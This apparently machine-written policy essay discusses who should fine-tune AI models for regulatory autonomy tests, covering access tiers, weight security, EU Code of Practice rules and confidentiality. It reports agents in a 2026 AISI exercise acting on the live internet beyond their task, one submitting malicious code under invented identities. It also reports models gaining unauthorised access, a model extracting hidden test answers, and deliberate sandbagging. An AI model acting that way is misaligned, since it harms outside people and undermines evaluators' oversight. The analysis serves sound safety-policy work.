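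Customers' experiences show how much of this work falls on whoever supplies the tasks. Cognition, which makes coding software, ran every attempt in its own virtual computer so that attempts couldn't interfere with each other. Cosine, another coding company, gave the model 30 tools, and some attempts ran to more than 100 messages. Cosine first gave partial credit, but the model learned to improve its code's style without reliably making the code work. Rewarding only code that passed the tests could remove most of the signal the model learned from, so Cosine had to buy more computing time to get enough successes. Mako, which trained GPT-5 to write code for graphics processors, found seven kinds of cheating in early attempts and had to change the grader.

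An evaluator preparing an autonomy test would face all of this on a larger scale. Suppose it has 200 practice tasks and the model makes 16 eight-hour attempts at each. One pass through the tasks then takes 25,600 hours of attempts, or about 51 hours with 500 practice environments running at once, and reinforcement learning usually needs many passes. An ordinary Gemini job takes hours to days, according to Google Cloud's *Quickstart* guide.

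An interface with tools can train long agentic behavior, but the published cases involve tasks much shorter than a working week. OpenAI has closed the service to new users, and it scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to shut down on December 11, 2026. Open-weight models are easier to train. For example, AWS added gpt-oss-120b to the models that customers can train without managing computers themselves (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

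### Working on the developer's premises

An evaluator's staff could instead bring their code and tasks to the developer, work on its machines, and take away whatever results the developer clears. Charnock and colleagues point to precautions from other industries, such as escorts, personnel screening and accounts that expire automatically. They also suggest giving each visitor only the access the job requires.

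On site, evaluators could in principle train all the weights, use a loss that depends on the model's internals, and build practice environments that run as long as their tasks require. They could also ask the developer's engineers for help when a run fails. But the developer would still control the machines and could load an older or weaker model, which evaluators would struggle to notice. Evaluators would also have to learn unfamiliar training software quickly, and any held-out tasks they brought would be stored on the developer's computers.

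### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted while it works, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware also produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside, which the developer and the evaluator can both check before sending in encrypted material. The developer would send in the weights, and the evaluator would send in the training code and tasks. Only outputs that both had agreed on, such as the final score, would come out.

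Part of this access has already worked in a pilot. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluator AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute put questions to a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the responses.

Training is much harder than answering prompts because it also has to store adjustments to the weights and repeat the calculation many times across many processors. Charnock and colleagues think that such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations. They also note that existing enclaves require all parties to be online at once, which would be awkward during a run of several days. For agentic training, the practice environments must either fit inside the enclave or communicate with it from outside through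 connections that could leak information.

The signed fingerprint lets the evaluator confirm which software processed which file, but not whether the file contains the model the developer will sell.

### A copy of the weights

An evaluator with its own copy of the weights can run all the training and testing on its own computers, using any method, as often as its budget allows. It submits nothing to the developer, who needn't learn anything about the tasks. But if the evaluator lacks the developer's training software and experience, it may bring out less of the model's ability than the developer's engineers would through an ordinary interface.

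The evaluator also can't tell from the file alone whether it has the final version, though it can compare the copy's answers with those of the public service. A regulator gets this access to a closed model only if the developer agrees or the law requires it, as the U.S. Senate bill would.

### Two ways to classify access

Long before most of these services existed, Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. They divided access into five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information such as its training data. They divided fine-tuning into supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a custom loss, and reinforcement learning.

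They found that sampling outputs was enough for many evaluations at the time, preferably after dedicated fine-tuning. They recommended that developers build a "research API", an interface that gives trusted outsiders at least supervised fine-tuning, and disclose more about the training algorithm. Disclosure would solve part of the trust problem by letting evaluators judge whether the method was suitable.

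Charnock and colleagues instead rank access by depth. They class unfiltered fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access and fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box access. They combine these tiers with the information an evaluator receives to propose three access levels, which they think correspond to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
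|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, reasoning, helpful-only versions | Minor updates and low-risk models | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds unfiltered fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients and custom loss functions | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result | More innovative |

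The last row describes a regulatory autonomy test quite well, since the model's release would depend on the result. Yet Charnock and colleagues report that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. That is more access than was usual in the past, but seeing a model's reasoning still counts as black-box access in this scheme.

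The scheme has no separate category for reinforcement learning, which fine-tuning for long tasks probably requires. It also puts every custom loss in the white-box tier, although the method that Thinking Machines uses gives the evaluator only log-probabilities, which are grey-box access. A regulator that copied the tiers into a rule might therefore deny evaluators a useful method because it is labelled white-box.

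Calls for deeper access are common. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends controlled but substantial access to model internals, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from that access, but the experiments on hidden abilities support its argument.

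### What "adequate" access means in the Code of Practice

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers who sign the code to give evaluation teams "adequate access" to carry out the evaluations in Appendix 3. This access includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores from which the model's probabilities come), chains of thought and other technical details. It also includes the model versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, but the appendix does not list fine-tuning.

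Access to gradients isn't enough for fine-tuning. Gradients show how each weight would have to change to reduce the loss, but under Bucknall and Trager's definition of this access, the researcher sees the gradients without changing the weights.

The better reading is that access is inadequate if an evaluation needs fine-tuning to meet the standards in Appendix 3 and nobody has given the evaluator a way to get it. A developer could argue that the drafters left fine-tuning off the list deliberately, since they mention it elsewhere in the same appendix. But the word "including" leaves the list open, and access is adequate only if the team can carry out the required evaluations. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and sandbagging, and it lists fine-tuning among the techniques. Appendix 3.3 mentions fine-tuning attacks as a way to test safeguards.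 Appendix 3.5 gives independent external evaluators the same right to adequate access.

On that reading, AL1 looks too low for most full evaluations, even though Charnock and colleagues treat it as the minimum under the Code. However, they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

Appendix 3.2 introduces fine-tuning with "such as", so fine-tuning is an example and not a fixed requirement. But developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If customers can fine-tune the model, or its weights are public, developers will find it hard to avoid fine-tuning it themselves. If neither is true, a developer can argue that only someone who stole the model could fine-tune it, and the question is then how likely theft is. The requirement to minimise sandbagging applies in both cases.

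The Code also does not specify who must run the training. A developer could fine-tune a copy to the evaluator's specification, let the evaluator test it and call that adequate. If the evaluator does the training, Appendix 3.4 requires the developer to take security risks into account, and Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on people who might get "read or write access" to unreleased weights. The Code does not specify whether fine-tuning a model through an interface, which changes the weights without revealing them, counts as write access.

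## Security of the weights and of the fine-tuned copy

Fine-tuning a model for an autonomy test creates two dangers. Someone may steal or leak the weights, and nobody can take them back once outsiders have them. The fine-tuned copy may also do harm while it practises or takes the test. Securing the weights does little to prevent this, because the copy can act through its tools even if its weights never leave the developer's machines.

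Anyone who steals the fine-tuned copy gets a model that has already had its refusals removed and been trained for long tasks. A thief with the original weights would still have to do both. The more expensive the training was, the more the copy is worth to a thief compared with the original.

### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran a taskforce on how to give outsiders secure access to AI models. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, many of them in three workshops between October and December 2025, and drew up a matrix that rates each type of access against each type of risk. High means that the access is a main route to the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and low means that it contributes only indirectly. These are the ratings for four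 of the access types, with a dash where the taskforce gave none:

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Writing to its internals | Access to its computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rebuilding it from know-how | Low | Medium | – | Low |
| Tampering with it | – | – | High | Medium |
| Bypassing its safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
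| Using it to do harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access that outlasts the job | Medium | – | High | High |

Write access to a model's internals lets someone fine-tune it, change its internal signals and alter its safety controls. Hurel and colleagues consider this the riskiest type of access, because an attacker who has it can change the model's behavior directly.

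That seems to conflict with the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which Hurel and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper. Those levels put fine-tuning in the middle tier, below a full view of the model's internals. But they describe how deeply an evaluator can examine and use a model, whereas the matrix describes what an attacker could do with the access. The matrix also has only one column for all write access, from sending training examples to an interface to overwriting any weight by hand.

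An evaluator who fine-tunes through an interface never receives the weights, so the theft risk is close to that of ordinary querying. Tampering matters most when other people later use the altered model. A hidden backdoor in a test copy can't harm customers if the developer keeps that copy out of its products. The other high ratings for write access concern bypassed safeguards, harmful use and access that outlasts the job, and all of these still apply to a test copy. A regulator should therefore limit who can read the weights to reduce the risk of theft, and limit what the copy can reach to reduce the risk of harm.

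Hurel and colleagues note that Meta gave its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, and that the full weights then leaked onto BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. To protect against theft, they recommend secure enclaves, environments from which nobody can export files, session logs, staff screening and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. They also recommend making credentials expire automatically and assessing an evaluator's security before granting any access. The developer would be responsible for all the technical controls and would share nearly all the procedural and contractual ones with the evaluator.

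Only one of the paper's listed controls mentions fine-tuning. It is to fine-tune in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but the paper doesn't explain what such a sandbox would need. The list has no entry for tampering, although tampering is one of the four risks rated high for write access.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say some of the attacks are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders get, though the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's. The taskforce looked only at closed models, and only at private evaluators and independent researchers. A government institute can't simply adopt the ratings, because it may have better-protected facilities than a private evaluator but also attract more determined spies. The paper concentrates on people who abuse their access or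 make mistakes, and largely leaves aside models that misbehave on their own.

### The Code of Practice on unreleased weights

Appendix 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how developers who sign it should protect unreleased weights. They must be able to account for every stored copy, for example with a secure register of the devices and locations holding copies. They must control copying, with an alert if anyone moves weights to a device the company doesn't manage. They encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, decrypt them only into temporary memory, and run them in hardware enclaves where appropriate.

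Under the rules for interfaces to the weights, the developer authorises each person and program that needs access, reviews those permissions at least every six months, and hardens the interface, for example by limiting how fast data can come out. Appendix 4.4 also calls for background checks on staff, and for sandboxes around the models to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere. A developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective.

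A fine-tuned copy is a set of unreleased weights, so these rules should cover it until the developer publishes or securely deletes it. The Code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights the public can download. A developer should check whether the exemption still applies after fine-tuning, since the training may have made the copy more capable than every downloadable model.

Limits on the speed of outgoing data protect large files better than small ones. At 100 megabits per second, a 200-gigabyte model would take about four and a half hours to transfer, but a 0.8-gigabyte low-rank adapter would take about a minute. This matters less for a closed model, because the adapter is useless without the original weights, but if the weights are public, a thief needs only the adapter. An evaluator who fine-tunes an open-weight model therefore has to guard the adapter as carefully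 as a developer guards a whole closed model.

The Code applies only to developers who sign it. If a developer sends weights to a government institute or a private evaluator, a contract or a statute would have to impose equivalent rules on the recipient.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

In the summer of 2026, agents acted against real people during tests at the AI Security Institute (AISI), even though nobody had stolen anything. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents attempted capture-the-flag challenges in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software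 project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The behavior began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour of that alert. Nobody had been monitoring the exercise specifically as it ran.

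AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems that were off limits, but didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

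AISI's report does not mention fine-tuning, and switching off a filter leaves a model's weights unchanged. The incident is therefore evidence about capable agents with few restraints, and only indirect evidence about fine-tuned copies. A fine-tuned copy could easily be worse, because AISI lists the agent's persistence among the causes and training for long tasks rewards persistence. A trainer can penalise attempts that leave the permitted area, but the model may learn to stay inside it only where the grader would notice.

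Reinforcement learning also involves far more attempts than a test does. A single pass through 200 tasks at 16 attempts each, for instance, takes 3,200 attempts. In AISI's exercise, about 8% of runs included an unsanctioned action. That exercise was difficult and gave open internet access, so its rate is weak evidence about other tasks, but even at a hundredth of that rate, a single pass would produce two or three attempts with an unsanctioned action. The copy therefore needs containment from the first day of training, when nobody yet knows how capable it will become.

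AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by October 1. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports three changes, made with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In a further analysis that October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models "behave as expected".

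### What an organisation needs before it holds a fine-tuned copy

By that standard, an organisation should not hold a fine-tuned copy until it can isolate the copy, watch it while it runs, account for every version and delete them all.

Isolation means no open internet access by default. The organisation can keep the tools an agent needs on a local server and replace websites with offline replicas. This makes the test less realistic and may lower the score if an agent lacks a tool it would have found online, so task writers should check that an agent can solve each task with what is available locally. Runs also need isolation from one another. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In an autonomy test, such help would also make the later agents' scores unreliable.

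The organisation also has to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A short program could catch such a mistake by trying to reach an outside address before each batch of runs, and cancel the batch if it succeeds.

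Those cases are also an argument for live monitoring. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Such a search can establish what happened but comes too late to stop it. Staff can't follow 500 practice environments running at once, so software has to flag suspicious actions and pause the run until someone on duty has looked at it.

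Halting runs can affect the verdict. If the regulator counts a halted run as a failure, eight false alarms in a test of 400 tasks could lower the model's score by two percentage points. The regulator should decide before the test whether the model gets another attempt after a halted run.

A register of copies is harder to keep for fine-tuning than for ordinary testing, because training software saves many versions of the model. Twenty saved versions of a model with 100 billion weights take up 4 terabytes, and each is a complete working model. Backups and the temporary files that let a crashed run resume may also contain the weights. The register should list every version, where it is, who has opened it and when the organisation must delete it. Adapters make the register easier to keep, because twenty of them take up only about 16 gigabytes and the original weights can stay with the developer.

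Nobody seems to have written detailed rules for deleting a fine-tuned copy. The RUSI taskforce's data-destruction clauses and the Code's reference to secure deletion come closest, but neither covers when the copy should be deleted. A developer whose model fails the test may want to appeal, and the copy is evidence for that appeal. Keeping only the training data, settings and original weights would allow somebody to repeat the training, but large runs rarely produce exactly the same model, so a score near the pass mark could change.

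One solution is to encrypt the tested copy and split the key between the developer and the regulator, so that neither can open it alone. Once the appeal period ends, either can make the copy unreadable by destroying its part of the key. The organisation could delete all other versions as soon as the test is over. These measures work only if nobody has kept an unencrypted version, and nobody can prove that, so the register has to be accurate from the start.

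### How the routes compare

Each route to fine-tuning leaves these dangers in different hands.

| Route | Theft of the weights | Harm by the fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Public fine-tuning interface | Weights stay with the developer | Limited, since most refusals and filters remain |
| Unfiltered interface | Weights stay with the developer | Depends on the tools that the evaluator connects |
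| Work on the developer's premises | No new site, but more people near the weights | Depends on the developer's isolation and monitoring |
| Secure enclave | The machine's owner can't read the weights | Harder to watch, since the enclave hides the run |
| Copy of the weights | A second site to defend | Depends entirely on the new holder |

With an unfiltered interface, the copy runs on the developer's servers while its tools may run on the evaluator's. If the evaluator connects those tools to the open internet, the copy can reach real people, and the developer may see only part of what it does. Both organisations therefore need to be able to stop a run, and each needs to know whom to call at the other.

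Nobody can look inside an enclave, so the parties have to agree on a monitoring program in advance and install it there. They also have to decide what the program may report, since a detailed alert could reveal a test task.

Outside evaluators have recently worked on a developer's premises. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The same precautions would suit an evaluator who came to fine-tune a model instead.

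### Whether security requires the work to stay with the developer

The risk of theft is a strong argument against sending the weights elsewhere, and a developer could argue that security alone settles who should do the fine-tuning. Suppose each site that holds the weights has an independent 2% chance of having them stolen in a given year. With two sites, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Even if the second site's risk is only 0.2%, the combined risk is about 2.2%, because the developer keeps its own copy. An institute or private evaluator that tests several companies' models would also be a more attractive target, because it would hold all their weights in one place.

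But that argument covers only one of the four jobs, holding the weights. An institute can do the other three without having the file.

The developer has no such clear advantage in containing the fine-tuned copy. Singh reports for Reuters, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, that an internal OpenAI research model exploited a configuration mistake on September 2, 2026, and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, with internet access barred for frontier training. So in 2026 containment failed at a government institute, at a developer and in tests that an outside partner had built. These cases can't be used to rank the candidates, because the organisations ran different tests and some searched for problems more carefully than others.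 But they show that a company can lose control of an agent even when it has the weights, the engineers and a strong motive to avoid scandal.

A government institute could become a good place for this work. AISI could call on national cybersecurity experts after its incident, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed secure fine-tuning methods among the tools the institute might develop. An accredited third party would have to buy or build most of this protection, so it has the weakest case for holding a closed model's weights. It has a much better case for working through an interface or on the developer's site.

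A security failure can also stop the testing, whoever holds the copy. OpenAI's halt lasted about a month. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them roughly a month later with new safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). A rule that makes sales depend on an autonomy test would need to specify whether a developer may sell a model that is still waiting when testing stops. Allowing the sale could let a developer that runs the training itself gain from its own security failure, but forbidding it could keep a harmless product off the market for months because of a lapse at the institute.

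Sometimes it may still be worth sending the weights to an institute, for example if the institute has good reason to suspect that the developer's interface is training a weaker model than the one on sale. The institute could hold the weights for a few weeks in a facility that already meets the conditions above. In the example with equal risks, a second site that holds the weights for one month instead of a year adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a loss.

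## Confidentiality of trade secrets and test tasks

Even if nobody steals the weights, fine-tuning a model for an autonomy test can reveal private information. The evaluator may learn how the developer builds its models, and leaks of these trade secrets cost the developer money. The developer may also learn what is in the test, which can change the verdict.

### What each side wants to hide

A developer may want to hide even the existence of an unreleased model. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. The most restricted information includes an unreleased model's capabilities, the timing of its evaluation and the developer's name. METR warns its staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens. It also warns them against denying that they have access to a model, because a few denials can reveal which one they can access.

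An evaluator with deeper access to a model can learn more of the developer's trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who sees log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and the width of its layers. A detailed account of the training data could help a competitor copy how the developer selects it. An evaluator who works for several companies might also pass know-how between them unintentionally. Fine-tuning also produces a record of which examples defeat the model's safeguards.

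The evaluator wants to keep its practice tasks, demonstrations, grader and especially its held-out tasks secret. If an expert needs a week to write and check each of 400 held-out tasks, replacing a leaked set would take one person about eight years. Some tests also use classified material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests in its *FMF Technical Report on Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment may be particularly helpful for these tests, because developers may lack the necessary data or expertise.

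### Who sees what in each arrangement

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the evaluator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trains on the evaluator's data | All the practice material, and the held-out tasks if the copy takes the test on its servers | The copy's answers and whatever the developer reports about the training |
| Evaluator trains through the developer's interface | Everything the evaluator uploads or sends to the model | The copy's answers, training scores and perhaps log-probabilities |
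| Evaluator trains on its own machines | Only what the evaluator chooses to share | The weights, the architecture and any training software the developer supplies |

A developer that trains on the evaluator's data has to let its engineers read the practice tasks, because they can't fix a failed run otherwise. A developer that wants a low score could use those tasks before submitting the model to train it to fail at that kind of task while leaving other skills alone. Oak, a model in the auditing game, had this kind of selective weakness and underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges. The regulator's fine-tuning might undo this training, but a developer with the practice tasks can try out that fine-tuning in advance and adjust the model until the score stays low.

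Knowing some of the held-out tasks would make this easier. In the 400-task example, the copy that scored 57% completed 228 tasks. Suppose the developer had learned 50 of the tasks, or one in eight, and taught the model to fail them in a way that survived the fine-tuning. The copy would lose about 28 successes and fall to the 200-task limit, which could decide the verdict.

A developer can also spoil a test by accident, if practice tasks get into the training data for its next model. That model's score will then partly measure memory of the tasks. This harms the developer, because the higher score may get its model restricted.

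An interface lets the evaluator choose the training but doesn't hide the tasks from the developer. The model runs on the developer's servers, so every prompt, command and tool reply passes through them during both the training and the test. The evaluator can keep the grader on its own computers, but the model may still extract its contents. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. If the developer logs such a run, the log may contain the answers too.

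An evaluator that fine-tunes the model on its own machines can keep the tasks secret. It must learn the architecture to run the weights, but the weights don't come with a description of how the developer chose its data or trained the model. If the evaluator also asks for the developer's training software, to avoid under-elicitation, it will learn some of those methods. The fine-tuned copy can also leak information, since language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. If the evaluator hands over the copy for an appeal, the developer may be able to recover some of the practice tasks.

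### Limiting what people learn

If practice tasks are separate from held-out tasks, a developer can see the practice tasks without seeing the test. This protects the test only partly, because practice tasks may have to resemble it to be useful, as they did for Oak, and a developer that sees good ones learns what kind of test is coming. The regulator can make the developer commit to final weights before sending it any tasks, which protects the current test but not the next one. For later models, the regulator can mix new tasks with old ones and check whether the model does suspiciously badly on those the developer may have seen.

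Non-disclosure agreements usually protect the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that let evaluators use confidential information only for their work for OpenAI. In one excerpt, the confidentiality duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Another counts the evaluator's "work product" as confidential information, so an evaluator that wrote practice tasks under this contract might not be allowed to use them on another company's model. A contract for a regulatory test should give the evaluator control of the tasks and forbid the developer's staff to use them for anything but the test.

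The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires independent external evaluators to have security protocols and to agree to protect commercially confidential information if they need to see it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model must follow the AI Act's confidentiality rules and the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy. The Commission assesses their security before appointing them and may dismiss them if they fail to maintain it.

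These promises are easier to enforce if only a few people know the secret. At METR, only the researchers on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers. They refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda" and work on a private copy of METR's software. A developer could similarly protect the evaluator's tasks by naming in advance the engineers who will run the training and keeping them from working on its next model for a while.

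Appeals make it harder to keep test tasks secret. A developer whose model gets restricted has a fair claim to see the tasks that decided the result, but showing them would spoil them for later tests. The European Commission has a procedure that might help, written for cases in which it may fine a developer. The Commission can show unredacted documents to a few named outside lawyers and technical experts, who must not work for the developer or pass the contents on to it. If one of them joins the company within three years of the investigation's end, both that person and the company must tell the Commission. But the developer's right of access doesn't cover the Commission's own confidential information, so the Commission might still withhold tasks it had written itself.

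*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes that auditors work with model weights in secure reading rooms like those used in intelligence and nuclear work. Visitors typically hand over their phones and belongings, the room blocks sound and electromagnetic signals, and staff regularly inspect it for devices left behind. Such a room could also protect test tasks, but because the host controls it, trade secrets are better protected in a room at the developer and test tasks in one at an institute. A secure enclave would depend less on the host. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cybersecurity risks, describes enclaves in which "no party needs to trust another" with its confidential information, but only for answering prompts, not for training.

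Classified tasks leave fewer options, because an institute can't normally send them to a developer's ordinary servers. Either the weights have to go to a classified site or the developer needs cleared staff and computers. A copy trained on classified demonstrations might repeat them, so the institute would probably have to treat the copy as classified too. The Code also mentions "proxy evaluations", which use substitutes for classified material. These avoid the restrictions on classified tasks, but somebody has to show that a model's score on the substitute predicts its score on the real tasks.

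### Whether the developer may keep logs

If an evaluator works through an interface, the developer's servers could record the entire test. Two EU rules address this.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code bars developers who sign it from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. A looser rule applies to external evaluators who help monitor a model once it is on the market. The developer may store and analyse their results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but may not train on their test runs without permission. Neither rule mentions data that an evaluator uploads for fine-tuning. The developer has to store that data at least until training ends, and could argue that it isn't an input to a test run. The evaluator should therefore get a deletion date into the contract.

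Article 2(3) of the European Commission's regulation covers the Commission's own evaluations, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. The Commission may require the developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This covers more kinds of record than the Code does. For example, the Commission could have the developer switch off a log showing only that someone used the model for six hours on Tuesday, which the Code doesn't forbid because the log contains no inputs or outputs. However, the Commission has to ask for logging to stop, while the Code's ban applies unless the evaluator gives permission.

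Some developers had already accepted limits on logging. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind and xAI reported that they did not log or keep evaluators' inputs and outputs. Anthropic used settings that prevented storage, and OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. These are the companies' own accounts, and an evaluator can't confirm from outside that logging is off.

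Developers also have a good security reason for keeping logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across many interactions, so software that checks each one separately will miss them. Attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit, and that in May attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. Someone who stole a key to an unfiltered fine-tuning interface could do much more harm, and a developer without logs might not notice.

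A developer that relies on the evaluator to report problems may hear about them late. AISI discovered on July 28 that agents had overstepped in its cyber exercise, but OpenAI heard about it only on August 3. In a separate test run by Irregular, an accidental internet connection let an OpenAI model break into a real website that shared a name with a fictional target. OpenAI then announced a review of its approach to outside testing, including the monitoring it expects. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review patterns in evaluators' queries, but under the Code a developer would need the evaluators' permission to do that before a model's release.

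A developer may be able to detect misuse without reading the tasks. In August 2026 OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's interactions. The content stays on computers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. A copy of the model practising break-ins would probably set off alerts constantly, so the two sides would have to agree in advance which ones mattered.

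More simply, the developer could record only how much each account uses the model, which might have been enough to expose the theft of METR's key. The evaluator would keep the full record and open the relevant part after an incident. The developer would get less warning than from full logs, but that seems reasonable to keep the test secret.

### Who may publish the result

Outsiders can't inspect secret tasks or an unreleased model, so they depend heavily on the evaluator's report. During its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

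OpenAI's published contract terms allow research publications only with its prior written approval. They treat the outputs of unreleased models, including unreleased versions of a model, as confidential. A fine-tuned copy made for a test will normally never be released, so an evaluator under these terms might need OpenAI's permission to publish the copy's score even years after the original model went on sale.

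When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. Both sides informally understood that the review was for confidentiality, not for conclusions about risk, and METR wrote that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

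METR had obtained better terms for its report on AI agents inside four companies in February and March 2026. The companies could redact their own non-public information, but they had no right to approve the report and received a draft only as a courtesy. But any of them could have left the project silently before approving the release of its information. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement.

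Another approach is to let an outsider read the full document and judge the redactions. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the company's argument and the redactions in the public version.

The Code gives evaluators some protection. A developer must include their available reports in its own report to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows, and must let them control publication. For tests after a model's release, the developer normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

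A regulatory autonomy test would need a firmer rule, because a developer that can block a report could hide a failed test. The evaluator should send the regulator the full result without asking the developer first. The public version could include the score, its margin of error and the training budget but leave out the tasks and the architecture. If the developer wants more removed, the evaluator could state whether the missing material affects its conclusions, as METR did in its report on the four companies.

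## Fine-tuning by the developer

If the developer fine-tunes its own model, most of the problems of access, security and secrecy disappear. The weights stay with the developer, outsiders learn nothing about how the company builds its models, and nobody has to design a special interface. The main remaining problem is that the developer sees the evaluator's practice tasks.

### What the developer brings to the job

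The developer is probably also better at this work than anyone else. For example, when OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, Wallace and colleagues used the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, web-browsing data from its Deep Research product, and demonstrations from an unreleased forerunner of o3. They had already tried the procedure on o4-mini. According to OpenAI, the team also checked its training settings with other researchers in the company and changed them where necessary. An outsider with the same weights and budget would have had none of this help.

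The developer can also start earlier, by fine-tuning unfinished versions of the model to find out which kinds of training work before the final version exists. An outsider who gets the model a few weeks before release has to learn this in those few weeks.

If a trainer with these advantages can't raise the score, a customer or a thief probably can't either.

### Why a low score is hard to trust

A skilled developer helps the regulator only if it tries hard to get a high score that would restrict its own product.

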